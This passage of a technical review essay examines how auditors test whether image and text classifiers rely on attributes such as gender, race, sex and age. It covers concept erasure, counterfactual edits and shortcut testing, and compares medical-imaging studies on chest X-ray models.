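Random directions are also a weak control for such small edits. In a representation with 512 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the head's weights, so removing it should change very little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) adds that results vary enough between random draws for a single draw to mislead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers a language model by adding directions to its internal state, one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the steering strengths tested. An auditor should use many random draws and also erase other real attributes that are about as common as gender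 and as strongly correlated with the label.

### Fixed heads and retrained heads

After erasure, the auditor can keep the original head or train a new one. Keeping the original tests whether its predictions depend on the erased signal. Training a new one tests whether any head could do the task as well without that signal, and Sharma uses "reliance" in this second sense. If the original head relies heavily on gender when hair alone would have been enough, it will do worse after erasure, but a new head may do just as well as the original did before.

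*LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the typical gap, across occupations, between how often a classifier correctly identified women's occupations and men's.

| | Occupation accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier restored about two-thirds of the lost gap, even though no linear probe could recover gender across the whole dataset. Gender information probably remained within occupations, where a new classifier could still use it.

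The choice of eraser also matters more with a fixed head. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear head retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. With a fixed head, the predictions will usually differ because the projections move the remaining information to different places. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Another eraser with the same guarantee for linear probes raised it to 3.24. An auditor who tried only the second eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model uses parts of speech.

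### How erasure can mislead

Under the conditions of Kumar and colleagues' Lemma 3.1, a gender probe also puts weight on hair. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that when INLP uses such a contaminated probe under these conditions, the first projection mixes the hair and gender features, and no later projection can separate them. If the probe uses hair alone, the projection damages the hair features and leaves gender untouched. Further rounds keep shrinking the representation and can eventually destroy all of it.

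Suppose the probe's direction in the toy network is again $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing it mixes gender into the hair feature, head A's only input, changing it from $h$ to $(h - g)/2$. A blond woman's score falls from 0.8 to −0.1, and a blond man's rises to 0.9. Head A, which made no errors and did not depend on gender before the removal, now misclassifies every blond woman. At CelebA's training proportions, its accuracy falls to 86%. An amnesic probing study would treat this drop as evidence that the original head relied on gender.

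Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They built classifiers that didn't use the suspected attribute, by training them on examples with only one value of it, and then applied INLP. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the attribute and label were correlated in the data given to INLP. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On a synthetic task, when they stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the attribute moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure.

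Closed-form methods such as LEACE avoid part of this criticism because they don't train a probe. But they use the overall difference between women and men, which includes hair colour. With a fixed linear head, the LEACE formula changes each score in proportion to $w\cdot\delta$, the gap between women's and men's average scores. Women are blond more often, so any accurate hair classifier has such a gap, and LEACE will change its scores even if it ignores gender.

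He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when label and attribute are correlated. If a score predicts hair colour and treats men and women with the same hair alike on average, its average must be higher for women overall, but erasure across the whole population does not allow that difference. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the differences between women and men *within* each hair class and leaves the difference that comes from hair colour. The auditor needs the label and attribute annotations to fit the edit, but not to apply it to new photographs.

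The next table applies both formulas to the toy heads at CelebA's training proportions. A positive score means "blond".

| Face | Head A | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE | Head B | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| Blond man | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Dark-haired woman | −1.50 | −1.71 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −1.55 | −1.47 |
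| Dark-haired man | −1.50 | −1.20 | −1.50 | −2.50 | −1.04 | −1.47 |

Ordinary LEACE creates a gender gap of 0.51 in head A. The task-conditional version doesn't change head A and removes head B's dependence on gender, which is what an auditor wants from a test.

In real representations, a single entry can mix the attribute with other features. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove the background from a ResNet-50's representations of bird pictures. Keeping only the entries that responded most to the bird raised a retrained head's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Learning new coordinates that separated bird from background raised it to 78.7%.

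Task-conditional erasure controls only for the hair label, so it may remove lipstick along with gender. Its guarantee covers only linear probes, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open.

### Replacing the attribute instead of deleting it

Another reply to Kumar and colleagues is that deletion is the wrong edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that delete a property with methods that change it to its opposite. It tests them on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, by editing BERT's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed that property, and *selectivity* measures how little it disturbed the grammatical number of another noun nearby. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the results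 for BERT's last layer.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (deletes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (deletes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (reverses, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (reverses, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each representation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

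The comparison may be somewhat unfair to deletion. Completeness was measured with separate probes trained on ordinary sentences, in which every subject is either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that such probes may work badly on a representation in which the subject is neither. They also tested only one task and didn't include LEACE. Still, asking what the network's answer would be if a man looked like a woman is clearer than asking what it would be if he had no apparent gender, and it matches the definition of reliance used here. For a linear head, an auditor can add the within-class difference $\delta_c$ to each man's representation and count how many answers change.

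### Gender in document retrieval

Erasure can also show that a performance gap has a cause other than the sensitive attribute. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) trained 25 dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and rank documents by how well the vectors match, from different random starting points. Gender was easier to extract from these retrievers than from the language models they were built on, and the retrievers did better on questions about one gender than the other. Both facts would make an auditor suspect that the retrievers rely on gender.

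The researchers then used INLP to remove gender from the question and document vectors. Compression of the gender labels fell to 1.4, where 1 means that a probe can extract nothing. The retrievers evidently used gender, because performance fell by about 5 points on questions that depend on it, such as one about the first foreign-born first lady, and did not change on questions about neutral subjects. This comparison is a better control than removing random directions, because general damage to the vectors should have affected both kinds of question.

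But performance fell equally for questions about men and about women, so the gap between them stayed the same. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the documents or the questions. For example, articles about women might be less informative. Orgad and colleagues had found that gender extractability did predict bias in some classification tasks, so the result doesn't carry over to every kind of model. INLP removes only linear information, and the study covers only one retriever design, in English.

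### Changing the input

Editing the input avoids the need to find gender inside the network. The simplest version adds a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image networks on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class, $j$. Their *spurious score* for a cue is

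$$\text{SC} = \Pr\bigl(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \ne j\bigr),$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue. It is the share of images that switch to the associated class when someone adds the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Scores in between need a judgement. The score also counts only changed answers, so it misses a cue that shifts every prediction slightly without changing any.

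Their main experiment gives a reason not to use explanation maps in place of a direct test. The maps and two other kinds of explanation couldn't reliably reveal a cue the user didn't already suspect, and the maps sometimes pointed to a cue the network didn't use.

Changing a person's apparent gender in a photograph is harder than adding a hospital tag. An auditor needs *paired counterfactuals*, two versions of a photograph that differ only in the person's apparent gender. An image generator trained on photographs like CelebA's may also lighten the hair when it makes a face look more feminine. The scores could then change because of the hair, just as a gender probe can pick up hair instead of gender. The auditor should therefore show people only the hair from both versions and have them check that it hasn't changed. The auditor should also make unrelated edits of similar size to measure how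 much editing alone changes the scores.

Text is easier to edit, and Ravuru and Srivastava automate the process. A language model proposes cues, each written as a short program that detects whether a text contains the cue. Cues that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data go on to the screening test described above. For each cue that passes, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the cue without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The measure of reliance is the average change in the probability of the associated label $y$,

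$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x).$$

A cue counts as used if this probability falls significantly and by more than a set minimum.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ten cues passed the statistical checks. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, although both were trained on the same data. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, which had an odds ratio of 10.01. A strong correlation with the label therefore didn't guarantee that a model relied on a cue, even when it relied on most of the others.

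On film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 cues tested, although the cues found there had average odds ratios of about 5. The cues were sentiment words, and the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the editor presumably replaced them with similar words. The result probably shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words, not that it ignores sentiment words altogether.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a text, and when cues occur together, the procedure removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat $\Delta p$ as an upper limit on what each cue contributes.

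### Choosing a test

The table gives a suggested order of tests for each combination of measurements. A probe score counts as high if a within-class probe clearly beats guessing, and the correlation is the one in the head's training data. An auditor without access to the representation can use only the error counts and input edits. An auditor who plans to reuse the backbone should also train a new head on data like those that later heads will learn from. The next section covers two further interventions from audits of chest X-ray models. One varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute during training, and the other subtracts the part of the representation that the attribute predicts.

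| Probe score | Correlation | Run first | Run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Errors in both groups that break the correlation | Within-class edit with the head fixed, then paired input edits if the results conflict or the stakes are high |
| High | Low | Within-class edit with the head fixed | Paired input edits, and a search for unlabelled features that link attribute and label |
| Low | High | Errors in both groups that break the correlation | A stronger probe and paired input edits, since a failed probe gives erasure no trustworthy direction to remove |
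| Low | Low | Errors in all four groups | Nothing if the gaps are small, otherwise added cues for partial proxies such as beards |

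## Medical imaging: race, sex and age in models that read scans

High probe scores led researchers to suspect that diagnostic networks use patients' race, and several groups later tested this. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which expert radiologists don't seem able to do. They also probed networks trained to detect disease and could recover race from them even when race was poorly correlated with the disease. They concluded that diagnostic networks are at risk of using race.

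*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a probe with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. The probe used the frozen representation of a *foundation model* (a large network pretrained for general use) and predicted patients' demographics better than the radiologists did.

Such probes may detect confounders rather than the attribute itself. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, apparently because they relied on known confounders.

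### What a race probe leaves open

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, use the example of a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour to illustrate how a model can encode an attribute without using it. A probe for shape can be perfect whether shape and colour are unrelated or perfectly correlated, with every cross blue and every circle orange. The researchers therefore treat a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. Calling it necessary is slightly too strong, because a linear probe can miss a signal that the model's prediction head uses.

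*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that networks trained to detect a single disease encode race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The paper interprets this as a sign that the diagnostic networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. But like a comparison with an untrained network, this comparison is better evidence of where the encoding came from than of whether the diagnostic networks used it.

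Differences in error rates are also hard to interpret. Glocker and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on two American collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. One task was to recognise X-rays with "no finding", where a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. A single cut-off that gave a 20% false positive rate overall gave rates for Black patients of 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. These fell to 20% and 21% after the researchers resampled the test sets to correct for differences in group size, age and disease prevalence.

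Differences in detecting *pleural effusion*, fluid around the lungs, mostly remained after resampling. In CheXpert, the network found 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards.

Glocker and colleagues then tested each network on the other collection. For Black patients, both networks had a false positive rate of 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, which suggests that the makeup of the test sets caused the differences. But the result would also fit a shortcut common to both networks. In both training sets, "no finding" was more common among Black patients' scans than among White patients' (10% against 8% in CheXpert, and 40% against 29% in MIMIC-CXR), so both networks could have learned the same link between race and "no finding".

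### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether its fairness changes too. Because age can be a legitimate clue to disease, they count its use as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their main example is age in networks that detect pleural effusion, and the test has five steps:

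1. Train a network for the disease and probe it for age. The probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a whole network trained to predict age gets it down to 6.4, so these two figures mark the available range.
2. Train the disease network again with a second head that predicts age from the same representation. Multiply the gradient that this head sends to the backbone by a chosen factor $\lambda$:

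$$\text{gradient for the backbone} = \nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}.$$

3. Repeat this for many values of $\lambda$. A positive value pushes the backbone to encode age, a negative one pushes it to make age harder to predict, and zero gives ordinary training. Brown and colleagues used 25 values with five random seeds each, which gave 125 networks.
4. Probe each network for age, and measure how much its disease head's error rates vary with age.
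5. Calculate the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness, leaving out networks that perform badly at the disease task (an AUROC below 0.8).

For step 4, they fit two logistic regressions that use age to predict whether the network will flag a patient. One covers patients with the disease and the other covers patients without it. The unfairness score, which they call *separation*, is the average size of the two age coefficients:

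$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\beta_{\text{ill}}| + |\beta_{\text{healthy}}|\bigr).$$

A score of 0 means that error rates don't rise or fall steadily with age. A score of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of age.

They ran the test on the original data, on a biased subset with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and on a balanced subset. They also tested race in a network that detects an enlarged heart (*cardiomegaly*) and age in a network that diagnoses skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding was associated with greater unfairness.

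| Task and attribute | Difference in average age between the classes | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly and race | – | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

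The effusion results show that encoding matters when the attribute is correlated with the label. Among networks whose age probes had similar errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), average separation was 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384 with biased data, a 24-fold difference that an auditor could not have detected from the probe scores alone.

The acne network looks like a counterexample to combining the two measurements, but the result is inconclusive. Acne was strongly correlated with age, the network encoded age well, and its error rates varied widely with age (a separation of 0.058 to 0.076). Yet changing the encoding did not significantly change the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the unfairness, such as differences in how a condition looks in different groups. However, the correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.18 for acne, close to the 0.22 that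 they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Brown and colleagues note that their test can detect a shortcut but can't measure how strong it is. It also requires recorded attributes, a wide range of encoding strengths, and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. The test uses 125 related networks to assess a way of training rather than the particular network a hospital might have bought, and an auditor who can't retrain the network can't use it.

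### Encoding and fairness across trained networks

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three seeds. They then probed each network's frozen representation with logistic regression. Their *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease or, for the "no finding" task, wrongly clears a sick patient.

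| Task | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are high, and a second set of networks, trained on 14 labels at once, also had positive correlations for every combination of task and attribute. But the reported p-values imply only about 24 to 34 networks per correlation, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 3,456 suggests. The networks also differed in their training settings, and a setting that increased both the encoding and the gap would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

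Gaps between patient groups varied widely by type of image. On eye photographs, the rate of missed retinopathy differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. For cardiomegaly, ordinary training left a 20-point difference in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar AUROC. DANN trains the backbone against a second network trained to predict the attribute, much like a negative $\lambda$ in shortcut testing. In the "no finding" task, however, networks with smaller fairness gaps between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The correlation between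 the two gaps was −0.85.

Fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on outside data was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. A hospital that chose the fairest network in the developer's tests could therefore end up with one of the less fair ones for its patients.

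Over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave a smaller average fairness gap than choosing the network with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. DANN was also the fairest of the six training methods on outside datasets. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-94}$ for one comparison between selection rules, but a rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a value that small. They presumably compared bootstrap resamples, in which case the p-value greatly overstates the certainty.

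### Twenty-four attributes in frozen models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, come closest to testing the auditor's two measurements together. They used 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR, linked to hospital records. They studied 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions, such as heart failure and diabetes. For each attribute, they measured how strongly six frozen foundation models encoded it and calculated its odds ratio with each of ten X-ray findings.

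They also measured how much predictions of each finding depended on each attribute, which gave 1,440 results. They did this by *residualisation*, which subtracts the part of the representation that the attribute predicts. For a patient with representation $z$ and recorded attribute $a$, the steps are:

1. Fit a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the representation from the attribute: $z \approx b + a\,v$.
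2. Subtract the prediction: $\tilde z = z - (b + a\,v)$.
3. Train a new logistic regression on $\tilde z$ to predict the finding.
4. Calculate the fall in AUROC:

$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUROC}(z) - \text{AUROC}(\tilde z).$$

For a binary attribute, $v$ is approximately the difference between the two groups' average representations. The subtraction shifts every representation in a group by the same amount, whereas the erasure methods in the previous section shift each one by an amount that depends on the representation itself.

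| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC) | Average size of log odds ratio | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | (R² of 0.555) | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.282 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | below 0.001 |
| Depression | 0.588 | 0.081 | below 0.001 |

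Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute, but removing it barely affected the predictions. Heart failure was harder to read from the representation, yet removing it had the largest effect. The size of the log odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence over all 1,440 results. Among the 22 yes-or-no attributes, encoding strength alone had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with dependence, but adding it to the odds ratio raised the share of variance explained by only 0.6 percentage points.

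This is good evidence that an auditor should look at label correlation first. Part of the relationship is almost guaranteed, though, because a new classifier will usually lose little without an attribute that has no association with the finding. The main regressions also treat encoding and the odds ratio as separate contributions, while the auditor's inference concerns cases where both are high. Testing that inference would require a term that multiplies the two.

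Race had a slightly larger average log odds ratio than age, and the models encoded it strongly, so both measurements would have led an auditor to suspect that the models relied on it. But the models depended on race only an eighth as much as on age. Kim and colleagues explain that race was strongly associated with only a few findings, and that these associations came largely from medical conditions correlated with race. A classifier that can detect those conditions may gain little from race itself.

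The regression was also better at ranking attributes than at predicting the size of the effect. For attributes left out of the fit, it explained 46% of the variance in dependence. For findings left out of the fit, it did better than a constant guess in only six cases out of ten. The attribute ranking was almost the same in all six models, with rank correlations of at least 0.969.

### Race gaps after removal

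Kim and colleagues then asked whether removing attributes would make performance more equal across groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026 without systematically changing the gaps between sexes or age groups. Across nine models, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC averaged 0.069. In the six main models, removing race changed the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened the gap to 0.079, whether or not race was also removed.

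They conclude that the gap doesn't come from a race signal that linear methods can remove, and that differences in how findings are distributed across groups are a likelier cause. Chance may also explain part of the gap. They measured it separately for each model and finding, as the difference between the highest and lowest of four groups' AUROCs, and some groups were small. Random errors tend to inflate such a difference, and editing the representation would not remove them. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767.

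More fundamentally, AUROC can miss reliance entirely. Head B in the toy network adds the gender feature to every score and misclassifies every blond man, but it still ranks every blond person above every dark-haired person. Its AUROC is therefore 1 overall, for men and for women, so there is no fall in AUROC or gap between men and women to reveal that it relies on gender.

Residualisation makes the problem worse. It subtracts the same vector from everyone in a racial group, so it shifts all of that group's scores from a fixed linear head by the same amount. This leaves the order of patients within the group unchanged, and therefore the group's AUROC too. The race gap could change only because Kim and colleagues trained new heads, so the fact that it barely changed is weak evidence about whether the original heads used race. Error rates at a fixed cut-off would have been a better test. Kim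 and colleagues report larger gaps of that kind for age and race (0.14 to 0.17 in specificity), but they tested the effect of removal on AUROC gaps.

### Limits of the residualisation results

Residualisation removes only linear information. A small nonlinear network could still predict sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (0.91) from the edited representations. When Kim and colleagues erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, the ranking of attributes by importance stayed the same, with heart failure about five times as important as sex or race. The ranking is therefore probably reliable, but a nonlinear head might use more demographic information than a linear one.

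*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes the work as a comparison between what a foundation model encodes and what its linear head uses. Kim and colleagues trained a new head after each removal, so they measured reliance in Sharma's sense, which can be low simply because other features supply the same information. Removing the three most important attributes together reduced performance by about 44% less than the sum of the reductions from removing each separately, which suggests considerable redundancy.

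The backbones were also frozen, while hospitals commonly use models that have been trained further. All the main results come from one hospital, where 60.5% of the X-rays were taken on portable machines and many patients were in intensive care. A smaller check on another collection reproduced the results for race, but that collection has no records of medical conditions, so it couldn't be used to test the relationship with the odds ratio.

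Kim and colleagues also calculated the odds ratios and the dependence from the same cohort, so anything unusual about its patients or labels could affect both. The diagnoses are partly circular, because an X-ray that suggests heart failure can lead a doctor to record it. Leaving out the five conditions that X-rays can help diagnose barely changed the slope between log odds ratio and dependence (0.027 compared with 0.029), so this circularity seems minor.

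### Shortcut or sign of disease?

High dependence isn't necessarily a fault. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so removing the heart failure signal may also remove signs of those findings. Sharma tried to distinguish this overlap from a shortcut, using six foundation models on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Removing age and sex reduced disease AUROC by 0.008 to 0.090 in all 12 combinations of model and task.

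Sharma then paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in the paired data, so a new classifier trained on it should not learn to use them as shortcuts. If removing age and sex information still lowers AUROC, the disease probably changes the image in some of the same ways as age or sex. To account for the damage that any such removal would cause, Sharma subtracted the AUROC lost when removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. No remaining loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, which suggests that the losses before pairing came from shortcuts. The smallest dataset, PAPILA, had only 79 pairs, matched on age alone.

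The matched test is not very sensitive to overlap. When Sharma artificially shifted the representations of glaucoma patients half a standard deviation towards older age, removing age and sex lowered the score by 0.125 in the full data but by only 0.007 in the matched test. The classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from correlated features, so the test could easily miss real overlaps.

How strongly a model encoded an attribute was again a poor predictor of how much the model relied on it. On PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images (an R² of 0.34 compared with 0.65). Yet removing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more, by 0.090 compared with 0.057.

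### Detectors that disagree

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods of detecting shortcuts, including probes, clustering and comparisons of predictions between groups, to the same chest X-ray representations. Across seven backbones and 2,000 CheXpert images, six to eight methods flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. However, three of the methods also flagged an attribute every time in artificial data that contained no signal. Of the remaining ten, three to five flagged sex, and three or four flagged age and race.

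The probe flagged sex for six of the seven backbones but never flagged age or race. Cajas and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations encode race in a weaker, more distributed or nonlinear form. Their probe setup may be a better explanation. Kim and colleagues' linear probes predicted race with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR, where Cajas and colleagues' probes did not flag it. Cajas and colleagues had only about 1,300 MIMIC-CXR images with recorded race, combined all patients who were not White into one group, and used fixed thresholds to turn scores into yes-or-no results. They acknowledge that such thresholds can hide differences, since age and race had identical detection patterns within every backbone.

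Agreement between these methods doesn't show that the model uses an attribute. Several of them measure the same differences between groups in different ways, so they can all detect the attribute even if the disease head doesn't use it.

### Why Yang and Kim reach different conclusions

Yang and colleagues found that networks that encoded demographics more strongly were less fair, and that removing the encoding made them fairer. Kim and colleagues, however, found that encoding an attribute was a poor indicator that a network depended on it, and that removing race left the race gap almost unchanged.

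Much of the conflict probably comes from what each group compared. Yang and colleagues compared networks that learned the same task from the same images, so the correlation between attribute and label was mostly constant while the encoding varied. Kim and colleagues compared attributes within the same models, and the odds ratios of those attributes varied widely. Both results can be true, and Brown and colleagues found both patterns in their effusion networks. Stronger encoding went with greater unfairness in the biased data, but networks with similar encoding differed greatly in fairness between the biased and balanced data.

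The two teams also measured unfairness differently. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a fixed cut-off, which change when a head raises or lowers the scores of a whole group. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs, which such a shift may not change. This difference could matter a lot, because Glocker and colleagues' networks had similar AUROCs across racial groups even where their error rates differed.

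Training the backbone may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to detect disease, so a correlation between the attribute and disease could strengthen the encoding of the attribute. Most of the backbones in Kim and colleagues' main analysis had never been trained to detect disease in X-rays. In Brown and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks, the age probe's average error fell from 11.8 to 9.2 years when age and effusion were more strongly linked in the training data. Sharma's experiments suggest that further training can also increase reliance. After Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, with almost no change in AUROC. On a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and disease, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

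Finally, the two methods remove different things. DANN changes the whole backbone during training and can suppress nonlinear information or damage other features. Residualisation only subtracts a fixed amount from each group's representations.

Neither group tested which of these differences explains the disagreement. Researchers could test this directly by keeping each head and cut-off in Yang and colleagues' trained networks fixed and removing the difference between racial groups within each disease class. If the gap in missed diagnoses then narrowed while the AUROCs stayed the same, the choice of measure would explain much of the disagreement.
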